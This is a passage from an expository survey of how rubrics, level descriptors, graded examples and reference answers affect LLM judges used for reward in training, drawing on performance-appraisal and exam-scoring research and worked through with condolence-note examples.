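Grouping treats every criterion in a group alike, but dependence often runs one way. An offer of dinner means little in a note that ignores the death, while naming the death is worth something without an offer. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model draw such dependencies as a graph, once for each rubric, with an arrow from each parent criterion to any child that relies on it. Activation arrows mark criteria that apply only in some circumstances. For instance, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

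When a parent fails, the child loses part of its credit. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

$$\hat{q}_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\big(\hat{q}_j+(1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if parent $j$ fails completely. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for activation. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 gives back the plain sum, and setting them to 0 with yes/no verdicts gives hard gates.

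A rubric can separate the two notes by making naming the loss a strong prerequisite for the offer of help. C's offer is then worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points and its total falls to 0.46, while B keeps its 0.7. The rule also makes a smaller reduction when the judge is unsure. A note that refers to "what happened last week" might score 0.6 on naming the loss, and its offer of help would then keep 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of its credit.

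Soft prerequisites gave the best results in training. Lv and colleagues trained two fairly old, small models on medical, writing and legal tasks with the same graphs and judges. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 66.4 with the plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with soft prerequisites, and the second model gave the same order. Hard gates probably did worse than no gates because of judge error, since one wrong verdict on a parent criterion cancels the credit for everything below it. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gates kept only 23% of the credit that responses properly earned on dependent criteria, compared with 65% for the soft rule.

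This seems to conflict with the success of all-or-nothing groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The results may differ because the judge there gives one verdict on a whole group, whereas these hard gates combine many separate verdicts, each of which can be wrong.

A simpler fix achieves part of the gain. When Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the child criterion itself ("offers help in a note that acknowledges the death") and went back to a plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the full method. The full method also depends on correct arrows in the graph, since randomly rewired arrows did slightly worse than none. Annotators accepted 91.7% of a sample of 180 arrows, but no one measured how many the model had missed.

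Prerequisites can only lower a score. They can't express alternatives, such as "offers help or shares a memory of him", or let a strength make up for a weakness. A reader who prefers B lets its warmth make up for the missing offer of help. Such compensation is harmful when easily satisfied items make up for failing an essential one, and the item verdicts alone don't show whether the compensation was harmful or reasonable.

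### A precedent from clinical examinations

Medical schools faced a similar problem with human examiners. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move through a series of stations, such as one where they take a history from an actor playing a patient. At each station, an examiner fills in a checklist and separately gives a global rating, on a scale such as clear fail, borderline, pass, good and excellent. The checklist provides the candidate's score, but someone still has to set the pass mark.

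The borderline regression method takes that decision from the global ratings. The examination board plots every candidate's checklist score against the rating and fits a straight line. The height of the line at "borderline" becomes the pass mark. Say the ratings run from 0 to 4, with borderline at 1, and the fitted line is

$$\text{checklist score}=42+12\times\text{rating}$$

The pass mark is then 54%. A candidate with 58% passes the station even if the examiner rated the performance a clear fail, and one with 50% fails even with a rating of "good". The examiners' overall judgments set the pass mark for all candidates but don't change any individual's score.

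That makes the method much weaker than a veto and much easier to audit. Both judgments stay on record for every candidate. If the line is nearly flat, or the points scatter widely around it, the checklist is not measuring what examiners value at that station. Developers could make the same plot for rubric scores. A line through notes A and B alone would slope downwards, by 0.06 in item score for each extra overall mark. Two notes are too few to support a conclusion, but a downward slope over several hundred responses would mean the items were rewarding the wrong things. With a small group of candidates or responses, a few odd cases can tilt the line.

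### What overruling costs, and what to record

All-or-nothing rules produce sparse rewards. When ProRubric merged each checklist into a single group, all eight responses to a prompt received the same reward in about two thirds of cases, and the policy learned nothing from those prompts. Judge errors also accumulate across criteria. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right on only 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each. At the same accuracy, and if errors were independent, a response that meets six criteria would pass a gate on all six only 74% of the time. Partial credit within groups, or soft prerequisites, reduces both problems.

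The other drawback is that nobody can retrace the score. When a group of eight criteria fails, the record shows a single "no" for the whole group. The judge also applies a paragraph that a model rewrote from the items, and the rewrite may have left out some of their content. ProRubric's automatic checks confirm that every item belongs to a group, but not that the group's paragraph still covers it. With implicit aggregation, the weights are missing too. A 4/10 for note A could mean that the judge found the note cold, or that the judge misread it and thought the offer of help was absent.

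An overruling rule can be checked only if the log records what it overruled. For each response, the log should include the item verdicts, the sum they would have produced, the final score, and the criterion or clause that changed the score, with the passage that triggered it. Note A's entry might read: items 1.0, final score 0.4, reason "reports the death as a fact and says nothing to the friend about it". Implicit aggregation doesn't produce item verdicts, so getting them takes extra judge calls, but an audit needs them only for a sample of responses. The log should also name the judge model and the version of its instructions, because changing either can change the weighting even if the rubric stays the same.

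With such records, a designer can count how often the judge applies the rule, have people read a sample of those cases, and regrade the same responses to see whether the judge overrules the item sum again. Fitting the final marks to the item verdicts gives an estimate of the weights the judge used. The judge's stated reason needs a separate check, because a model can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with the mark. The designer can test the reason by adding an offer of dinner to note B, or a sentence of real feeling to note A, and seeing which edit changes the score.

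## What do written descriptions of each score level contribute?

A mark of 4/10 for note A is easier to dispute if someone has written down what a 4 looks like. Industrial psychologists found that supervisors rating employees attach different meanings to the same words. *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity* (Finley, 1975) describes an experiment in which people ranked fourteen adjectives for job success from best to worst, and the rank of "satisfactory" ranged from fifth to eleventh. Labels can also push every rater in the same direction. According to *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters*, the usual labels are more negative than people had assumed, which drives ratings towards the top of the scale.

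### Building a scale from incidents

In 1963, Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall proposed marking the points on a scale with examples of behaviour instead of adjectives. Psychologists call the result a behaviorally anchored rating scale, or BARS. People who know the job supply most of its content, in five steps. The hospital nursing examples here are invented.

1. Experienced staff describe critical incidents, which are occasions when someone did the job notably well or badly. They usually include the circumstances and sometimes what came of it. This can be a large undertaking: a study of military officers used more than 3,000 incidents.
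2. The designers sort the incidents into dimensions, such as "dealing with relatives" and "teamwork", and define each one.
3. A second group receives the definitions and the unsorted incidents, and assigns each incident to a dimension. This is retranslation, named after the practice of checking a translation by translating it back. The designers keep an incident only if enough people return it to its original dimension, often 50 to 75% of them. If 17 of 20 nurses put "sat with a widow after the shift ended" under relatives, it stays. If only 9 put "told the doctor that the family was worried about pain relief" there and 8 choose teamwork, a 60% rule removes it.
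4. Judges rate how effective each surviving behaviour is, on a scale of five to nine points.
5. The designers drop incidents on which the judges disagree, for example those with a standard deviation of 1.5 or more. If half the judges give "rang the family at 3 a.m. to report the death" a 6 and half give it a 2, the standard deviation is 2 and the incident goes. For the others, the average rating fixes their place on the scale.

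A finished scale for "dealing with relatives" might look like this:

| Position (1–7) | This nurse could be expected to… |
|---|---|
| 6.4 | find a quiet room, sit down with the family and ask what they want to know |
| 5.3 | notice a relative waiting alone and find someone who can answer questions |
| 4.1 | answer questions accurately, but not check whether the family has understood |
| 2.8 | tell relatives to wait for the doctor, without saying for how long |
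| 1.5 | discuss a patient's death in the corridor where the family can hear |

The supervisor marks a point anywhere from 1 to 7. She judges which of these behaviors would be typical of the nurse, even if she hasn't seen him do any of them, so the anchors guide her judgment without replacing it.

Most rubric authors skip the checks in steps 3 and 5. Retranslation shows whether people can tell the dimensions apart, and the scaling shows whether they agree on what is good. But dropping disputed incidents removes behaviour that matters and that people disagree about. For example, some raters may think a joke in a condolence note is its best line while others think it is the worst, so the joke would probably never be kept as an anchor.

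### Did the anchors make ratings better?

Some early results were encouraging. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of research on performance appraisal, describes a 1973 study by Campbell and colleagues in which senior staff rated 537 department store managers, both on anchored scales and by reporting how often each behaviour occurred. The ratings on the anchored scales were less lenient, showed less halo and separated the dimensions better. However, raters had helped to develop the scales, so they knew them unusually well. In a 1978 laboratory study by Borman, people rated videotaped performances that experts had already scored. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.69 for managers and 0.64 for recruiting interviewers. This shows that carefully built scales can work under controlled conditions, but not that the anchors were the reason.

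Comparisons with simpler formats found smaller differences. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), pairs of supervisors in two hospitals rated nurses on an anchored scale from another setting and on a plain numerical one. With the anchored scale, the raters agreed slightly more and were slightly more confident in their ratings. In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), 30 graduate students rated professors on anchored scales, on the same dimensions without the anchors, and on dimensions the researchers had picked beforehand. All three sets of ratings were lenient and showed some halo. The study included only three professors, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

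In a 1975 review, Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis concluded that the main strength of BARS might lie in the dimensions that the procedure produces, more than in having behavioural rather than numerical anchors. In 1980 Landy and Farr reviewed what Landy later recalled as hundreds of articles from the preceding thirty years. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* reports that they found no format unequivocally better. They proposed a moratorium on research into formats. By 1991 the National Research Council could cite several reviews which agreed that format made very little difference to the quality of ratings, provided that the dimensions and anchors were clearly defined.

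That proviso matters a great deal because, as the Council points out, researchers in some of the comparisons had used the BARS procedure to produce the dimensions for every format. Those studies compared behavioural anchors with other anchors on the same well-defined dimensions. They give reason to doubt that behavioural anchors add much, but they don't show that defining and retranslating the dimensions was wasted work. Managers in the 1973 study found that this work, though very slow, helped them understand which behaviours mattered.

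Some later findings suggest that format matters after all. Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, say that BARS in structured job interviews are associated with higher reliability, better prediction and less bias. Marking an interview answer is more like marking a text than a yearly appraisal is, because the rater has just heard the answer. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, raters agreed more when their training suited the format they used.

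### Hiding the order, or counting the behaviour

A supervisor can see which end of an anchored scale is the good one, and can raise a friend's rating without difficulty. In 1972 Blanz and Ghiselli proposed the mixed standard scale to make this harder. They wrote three descriptions for each quality, at a high, average and low level. For diligence, the high description was of someone who works much harder than the job requires, and the low one of someone a little lazy who does only what he must. The rater sees the descriptions for all the qualities in random order. For each one, he says whether the employee is better than the description, fits it or is worse. Someone else then works out the rating:

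| High description | Average description | Low description | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | 7 |
| Fits | Better | Better | 6 |
| Worse | Better | Better | 5 |
| Worse | Fits | Better | 4 |
| Worse | Worse | Better | 3 |
| Worse | Worse | Fits | 2 |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | 1 |

Three possible answers to each of three descriptions make 27 combinations, 20 of which are illogical. For example, nobody can be better than the high description and worse than the low one. Illogical answers are therefore a sign of careless raters or unclear descriptions, and finding them doesn't require a second rater. Finley reports that Blanz divided employees by the number of such errors in their ratings, and that ability tests correlated more strongly with the ratings in the group with fewer errors. If the tests were valid, the more consistent ratings were also more accurate.

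The consistency check should also work for an LLM judge, even though friendship doesn't bias its scores. A designer could send the judge each level descriptor separately, without its number, and ask whether the response is better than the descriptor, worse, or a match. This takes several calls per response, so it would suit a sample better than a full training run.

Over a year, the same nurse may behave like the 6.4 anchor on some days and the 2.8 anchor on others, and no single point on the scale describes that. On a behavioural observation scale, the rater instead says how often the nurse does each thing, from almost never to almost always, and the score is the sum of the answers. Pulakos (1984), in *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*, designed separate training for the two formats because they make different mental demands on raters.

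Counts can be unreliable when they depend on memory. The National Research Council cites research suggesting that supervisors remember general traits more than particular acts, so a supervisor who reports how often a nurse did something may be estimating the frequency from an overall impression. An LLM judge has the whole text in front of it, so it is more reasonable to ask it for a count, such as how many claims in a report lack a source. But that count is still a sum of items and has the same drawbacks as any other sum.

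### Prometheus and its successors

In 2023, Kim and colleagues brought written score descriptions to model graders with Prometheus, an open language model trained to mark responses from 1 to 5. It uses a rubric written for the quality being graded, with a short description of each score. The appeal was that a developer could define a new quality in a few sentences and have a fairly small model grade it. Prometheus 2 followed in 2024.

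General-purpose models have since taken over much of this work, because they can follow a rubric in the prompt without special training. Rao and Callison-Burch use Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges, though Yu and colleagues trained their own specialised grader. The descriptors have stayed in use longer than Prometheus because they work as a prompt for any model.

In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested how much these descriptions help. They collected eight datasets in which people had rated summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to problems on 34 qualities. They then gave judges increasingly detailed prompts. In the shortest, they asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. The next added the name of the quality, such as "logicality". The fullest added a definition and, where the human raters' guidelines had them, descriptions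 of the scores. For logicality in stories, a 1 meant the story was full of absurd things and a 5 meant it fully complied with common sense. The table gives the judges' average correlation with the human ratings.

| Judge | Quality score only | Quality named | Levels described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
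| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Across the six judges, naming the quality raised the correlation by about 0.04 on average, and describing it and its levels added a little under 0.02. The reviews of BARS reached a similar conclusion, that most of the benefit comes from telling raters which quality to look at. The two smallest general models gained most from the descriptions, GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing, and Phi-3 did worse with them.

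With the full rubric, Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.266, lower than any of the six general models, and its results with the shorter prompts were too poor to report. The test was somewhat unfair because Kim and colleagues had trained Prometheus 2 on examples that included a reference answer, while Murugadoss and colleagues left reference answers out.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the two story datasets, the fullest prompt raised the correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. On a dataset of conversations, the correlation stayed at 0.426. For harmlessness it rose from 0.749 to 0.928, but for insightfulness it fell from 0.444 to 0.339. The benefit was largest for qualities that concern a reader's engagement, such as empathy and surprise. A judge can apply a serviceable definition of fluency without being given one, but the definition of a surprising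 story may depend on what the people who collected the ratings had in mind.

Descriptors can't make up for a judge that doesn't understand the task. On logical correctness, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a 0.68 correlation with human scores, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. The weaker judges regularly gave illogical solutions high marks, and Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that a judge must be able to solve a problem itself to grade solutions to it. Defining a score of 1 as "incorrect" doesn't help a judge that mistakes a wrong proof for a correct one.

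The pattern suggests that stronger judges need descriptions less, at least for familiar qualities, but all these models are old by now, so the experiment can't confirm that for current ones. It also measured the benefit only through correlation, which ignores a constant shift. If a judge marks everything one point too high and the descriptors correct this, the correlation doesn't change. The correction makes no difference in GRPO either, but it does matter when a score has to clear a pass mark or when developers compare scores from two different judges, because everyone then needs the same idea of what a 4 is.

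### How many levels?

According to the National Research Council's summary, Landy and Farr also found that human raters become no more reliable with more than five categories, and less reliable with fewer than three or more than nine. The 0–10 scale in Weng and colleagues' reward has eleven. Findings about supervisors don't establish the best number for language models, but a designer who asks for eleven levels should be able to say how a 6 differs from a 7.

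More levels let a judge separate good from excellent, which yes/no criteria do poorly, but they also give the judge more chances to be slightly wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with labels for six criteria, and had Gemini-3-Flash judge them in early 2026. On factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, the judge matched the label 87% of the time. On satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity, which all had ordered levels, it matched the label 38 to 58% of the time and was within one level 85 to 93% of the time.

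These results don't show that yes/no scales are more reliable. A random guess is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. Factual accuracy may also be easier to judge than helpfulness, whatever the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against using these results to rank the types of criterion. The labels are also uncertain. When 50 conversations were annotated again, agreement with the original labels averaged 0.69 on kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fair comparison would have the same judge rate the same quality on both scales.

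The judge still ordered responses well, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.79 on the four graded criteria, but it chose scores at the ends of the scale too often, and its total scores averaged 0.17 too high. A judge like this is more useful for ranking responses than for deciding whether one deserves exactly a 3. Merging the levels into pass or fail hides errors that don't cross the cutoff, but it also discards every difference between responses on the same side.

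A judge can also have the opposite fault of giving nearly everything the same score, in which case adding levels to the scale doesn't help. Murugadoss and colleagues found that most of their judges gave stories much the same score for empathy, while people's scores varied widely.

### Describing warmth

The four items in the condolence rubric leave out warmth, which is most of what separates note B from note A. A designer could describe it in five levels:

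| Level | Warmth |
|---|---|
| 1 | The note would add to the friend's distress, for example by telling them how to grieve. |
| 2 | The note is civil, but says nothing to the friend about what the death means to them. |
| 3 | The writer says they are sorry, in terms that would suit any bereaved friend. |
| 4 | As level 3, and the note recalls something particular about the father or the friend's life with him. |
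| 5 | As level 4, and those particulars shape the whole note, so that it would make no sense sent to anyone else. |

These descriptions avoid phrases like "fairly warm" and "very warm", which would bring back the problem with adjectives. They also leave out practical help, which the checklist already covers. Before using them, the designer can remove the numbers, shuffle the five sentences and ask a colleague to put them back in order. If the colleague can't, a judge probably can't apply them consistently.

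Note A belongs at level 2. Note B belongs at level 5 because it is about this particular father throughout. Suppose the warmth level replaces the overall mark in Weng and colleagues' formula, with levels 1 to 5 counting as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At $\alpha=1$, A gets (1.0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 and B gets (0.7 + 1.0)/2 = 0.85. Each level changes the reward by 0.125. If the judge misplaces only one note, by one level, B still scores higher. If it puts A one level too high and B one level too low, A scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.725.

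A fourth note, D, reads: "I heard that your dad died on Sunday. He's the only man who ever beat me at chess and then apologised for it. Dinner at mine on Thursday, no talking required." It meets all four items, so its item score is 1.0. For warmth, it has the particular memory that level 4 requires, but the writer never says they are sorry, which level 3 requires. One careful judge could put it at level 2 because the writer says nothing directly about the friend's grief. Another could put it at level 4 because the memory and "no talking required" express sympathy without naming it. The reward is 0.625 on the first reading, the same as A's, and 0.875 on the second, higher than B's.

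The designer could change level 3 to "the writer shows sympathy, directly or indirectly". D could then reach level 4, but only if the judge considers "no talking required" sympathetic. It is sympathetic between two people who have teased each other for twenty years, but it would be abrupt from a new colleague. If the prompt doesn't say who the friend is, no wording of the levels can settle whether the phrase is sympathetic.

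A mixed standard version of the scale would at least reveal the problem. A judge who compares D with each description separately might say that it fits level 4 but is worse than level 3, which is one of the illogical combinations. The designer could send such notes to a person for a decision, then record it by adding a sentence under the level or keeping the note as a graded example.

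## What do graded example answers contribute?

Note D becomes a graded example if the designer keeps it with the score she settled on. Large examinations have long relied on these, because hundreds of scorers can read the same scoring guide and still disagree about how good an essay must be to earn a 4.

### How examiners use anchor papers

Before scoring starts, senior readers do range-finding. Each reader scores a sample of real scripts alone. They then compare scores, argue about the differences and set aside the scripts they can't agree on. They choose anchor papers for each score from the rest, often including some that only just reach it.

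Scorers learn the standard from graded example answers. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American schoolchildren. According to NCES's *Training Packets*, each scorer gets the question, the scoring guide, the anchor papers, practice sets and qualifying sets. Scorers usually mark and discuss the practice papers, then must mark the qualifying papers accurately enough to be allowed to score real ones.

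Training wears off, so the checks continue during scoring. According to NCES's *Calibration*, every scorer on a team may mark the same 10 to 20 papers after lunch or any other long break, so that the trainer can see who has moved away from the anchors. Many examination boards also seed scripts with agreed scores into the queue without telling the scorers. If a scorer averages 3.1 on seeded scripts whose agreed average is 3.5, she has become too severe. When a question returns in a later year, the new scorers can mark some of the old papers again. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) examines the design of this check.

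### Where "adequate" falls

A level descriptor describes the quality that separates one level from the next, but not how much of it is enough. Level 4 for warmth requires "something particular about the father". "He loved his garden" is a detail about him, but it would fit many fathers. If the graded examples include a note with that line and a score of 3, the judge knows the line falls short of level 4.

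*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* tested how much the choice of anchors affects scores. Two groups of raters used the same rubric on the same writing samples, but one group had anchor papers from a single school grade and the other had them from three grades. Their ratings differed in size and in rank order, and the study presumes that the anchors caused this rather than a general difference in severity between the groups. The change in rank order matters more than the change in size for training a model with GRPO.

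### Few-shot calibration

Instead of holding training sessions for an LLM judge, the developer puts the graded examples in the prompt, and the model reads them again with every response it marks. This is called few-shot prompting, and a prompt without examples is called zero-shot.

In Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch use graded examples to calibrate the judge on one criterion at a time. The judge sees a few submissions, three by default, each with the correct verdict on that criterion. The software balances the examples between "met" and "unmet" so that the judge doesn't infer that most submissions pass. This precaution is reasonable because in their chemistry data, 93% of students met one particular criterion, so five examples drawn at random would all be passes about 70% of the time.

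That data, RiceChem, consists of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders marked on 27 yes/no criteria. On 819 verdicts held back for testing, Gemini-3-Flash matched the graders 78.0% of the time without examples and 80.7% with five. Adding the examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch don't claim statistical significance, because verdicts on the same student's answer aren't independent. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on the graded answers reached 86.8%.

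Examples didn't clear up every misunderstanding. One criterion gives credit for partly explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy. In a separate run with five examples, the judge agreed with the human graders on only 5 of 32 answers because it kept giving credit they had withheld. The graders may have ticked "partially explains" only when an answer hadn't already earned credit for a full explanation, an unwritten rule that is hard to infer from a few verdicts.

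In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the effect of graded examples depended on the judge. Removing the examples lowered exact agreement with the labels by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B was a weak judge that agreed with the labels no better than chance when it had the examples. Each configuration was run only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

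### Essays and short answers

The gains are larger when a judge has to score a whole piece of writing. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, had GPT-5.1 score 450 essays by American secondary students on a scale of 1 to 6. The judge always had the full official rubric, and in one condition it also had 12 scored essays, two for each level. Adding these examples raised agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), from 0.566 to 0.717. QWK penalises each error by the square of its size, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

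| Human score | Essays | Exact matches, rubric only | Exact matches, rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 120 | 55.8% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 168 | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| 4 | 103 | 42.7% | 61.2% |
| 5 | 26 | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 0% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement is at levels 4 and 5. The rubric describes a 4 as "adequate mastery", and without examples the judge was too strict with adequate essays. The rubric's wording was the same in both conditions, so the examples must have moved the threshold. Agreement also rose, from 0.592 to 0.745, in a version where three specialist judges marked content, structure and language and a fourth combined their scores under veto and capping rules. Idowu and Almasoud used one set of 12 examples, so their study doesn't show how much a different set would have changed the results.

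QWK also rises when examples merely correct a judge that is too severe with everyone. Correlation doesn't rise in that case, but it did rise with examples in an experiment in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025). GPT-4o, now an old model, marked short answers from a data structures course out of 100. The correlation with instructors' grades was 0.64 with no examples and 0.80 with five random graded answers to the same question. The prompt had no rubric, so the examples were the only guide to how the instructors marked. Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlation over more than 80 questions together, so part of the gain may come from the judge learning which questions the instructors had marked generously. That wouldn't help it rank answers to a single question.

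Other results are weaker. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) found no clear systematic difference between zero-shot prompts and prompts that combined examples with step-by-step reasoning. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B, another older model, 101 school-leaving exams and detailed descriptions of the grades. Adding the most similar graded exam raised QWK for the final grade from 0.29 to 0.48. This was a large gain, but under a third of the final grades, which were on a five-point scale, matched the human ones.

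### When the judge copies the wrong thing

A judge can give a response the same score as an exemplar because their wording is similar. Suppose the prompt includes note D with a 4 for warmth. Another note reads: "I heard that your dad died on Sunday. He's the only man who ever borrowed forty pounds from me and never paid it back." It follows D almost phrase for phrase, but there's no affection in it.

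Retrieving the graded examples most similar to each new response makes this kind of match more likely, but it worked well for short answers. Zhao and colleagues got a correlation of 0.88 with the five most similar answers and 0.80 with random ones. A short-answer question has a limited number of common answers, so the nearest graded answer often makes the same point or mistake as the new one, and its grade is usually right for both. But two essays can be similar in topic and vocabulary and still differ greatly in quality.

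Kubesch and colleagues found that example texts similar to the exam being graded helped the judge in one format and misled it in another. In the second, the judge graded several examples in turn and saw the correct grade after each guess. When these examples were similar to the exam, the judge's grades moved towards those of the latest examples. A fixed set of one excellent, one average and one failing exam worked better.

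Order also mattered. When Kubesch and colleagues presented exams from best to worst, the judge marked too harshly, and when they reversed the order, it marked too generously. Mixed orders didn't solve the problem, because the judge then did worse on good and bad exams. Grading each exam once in each sorted order and averaging the two marks might cancel part of the error, but it would double the amount of grading.

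In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) measured these effects more systematically on six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now obsolete. He had them score 72 essays with 118 prompts, which contained up to three examples in every combination of high, medium and low scores. For the last GPT-3.5 version, his coefficients imply that ending the prompt with a low example instead of a high one lowered an essay's mark by about 0.4 on a five-point scale. For the steadiest GPT-4 version, the drop was about 0.06. The number of examples at each level had a smaller and less consistent effect. More low examples lowered one GPT-3.5 version's marks and raised another's.

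One GPT-4 version agreed best with human scores when it had no examples. Yoshida concludes that each version, even a minor update, needs its own test. Developers could borrow a method from examination boards, which mark old papers again, by keeping a set of graded responses out of the prompt and having each new version of the judge mark them.

Graded examples can also share a style. If every high-scoring condolence note in the prompt is long and solemn, the judge may treat these traits as part of the standard and mark D down for its joke. None of these experiments with LLM judges varied the style of the examples while keeping their scores fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown. A sensible precaution is to show each style at more than one score, such as one joking note that deserves a 4 and another that deserves a 2.

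### Examples on either side of a boundary

The most deliberate attempt to stop judges relying on surface resemblance uses pairs of similar answers with different scores. For warmth, a designer might choose these two:

- "I'm so sorry about your dad. He was always kind to me, and I'll miss him." (3)
- "I'm so sorry about your dad. He always kept a chair for me at Christmas, and I'll miss him." (4)

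The two notes share most of their wording, so the judge has to look at the detail about the chair. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such pairs. Its program starts with sets of graded answers, puts each set in a judge's prompt and tests how well the judge marks other answers. It then adds or swaps in answers that closely resemble one already in the set but have the next score up or down, and keeps the sets that work best. A language model also writes a reason for each score, explaining why the answer doesn't deserve the next score up or down. For the second note, this might be "a 4 and not a 3 because the chair belongs to this family's Christmas, and not a 5 because the rest would suit anyone". The program then searches again with the new reasons.

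With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this raised accuracy on teachers' answers about mathematics teaching from 59% with the dataset's own examples to 71%, and QWK from 0.54 to 0.67. Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one level. On high school physics answers, where the dataset came with no worked examples, adding random examples raised accuracy only from 74% to 75%, while adding the chosen set raised it to 92%.

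Choosing examples near boundaries may not explain the whole gain, because the program also tries out many sets of examples and writes reasons for the scores. Chu and colleagues do not report how much each part contributes. A rival method that searches for good examples without targeting boundaries reached 66% on the teachers' answers, so the search alone accounts for a good part of the 12-point gain. The test sets are small, with fewer than 50 answers for each teaching task.

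### How many examples to show

Most of these studies used between 3 and 16 examples, and the first few usually produced most of the improvement. In a separate series of runs on the chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch got 77.2% accuracy with no examples, 79.0% with three, 80.0% with five, 79.7% with ten and 80.8% with twenty. For the Austrian exams, which are much longer, adding examples lowered QWK from 0.48 with one similar exam to 0.47 with four and 0.38 with seven.

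Some advice from research on search engines goes in the other direction. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports that McKechnie and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing examples for judging whether a document is relevant to a query. They tested one small model and recommended using many examples, all from the same query. But *LLMs as Assessors* describes supplying examples for every query in a large collection as impractical.

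Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because it may use thousands of prompts, each with its own rubric. Grading twelve responses for each of 5,000 prompts would take 60,000 human gradings. Reusing graded examples from other prompts requires less grading and can still show how strict to be, but a condolence note marked 4 does little to show what a 4 looks like for a tax question.

A developer can also use sample responses to choose checklist items, without showing the responses to the judge as examples. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested candidate criteria on six responses per prompt, ranging from weak to strong. They favoured criteria that separated the responses and on which different judges agreed. When they selected on this basis alone, 17.8% of the chosen revisions didn't fit the task. After they added a step to remove unsuitable criteria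 before selection, the rubrics picked the better of two new responses in 49.9% of 750 pairs. Rubrics from a model simply instructed to write valid, discriminating and stable criteria did so in 48.4%, or about 11 fewer pairs.

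## What changes when the grader sees a reference answer?

A reference answer shows what a good answer to this particular prompt contains, unlike a graded example from another prompt. Developers can show the reference to the judge at scoring time, or they can give it to the checklist writer, usually another language model, and have the judge work from the checklist alone.

Suppose the reference for the condolence task is this note: "I was so sorry to hear that your father died. He taught me to ride a bike in your back lane and never once lost his patience. I'll bring dinner on Thursday." A judge that sees the note can compare a response with any feature of it, including its tone, but may weigh those features differently each time. A checklist writer chooses the features once, and might take "recalls something particular about the father" and "names a day for the help it offers" from this note.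 The designer can read those criteria and delete one, but any quality the writer doesn't turn into a criterion is lost.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested both uses in training. Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B and their judge gpt-4o-mini, both small models that are now old. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers, and had GPT-4o and o3-mini write a rubric for each prompt from its reference. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items. They then trained the policy separately on five kinds of reward:

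- a plain rating from 1 to 10;
- a reference-guided rating, also from 1 to 10, for how well the response compares with the reference;
- four generic criteria, such as concision, that were the same for every prompt;
- the prompt's own rubric with explicit aggregation;
- the prompt's own rubric with implicit aggregation.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the plain rating on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It beat the reference-guided rating by a small but consistent margin. The generic criteria did poorly, and Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the criteria missing what each prompt specifically required.

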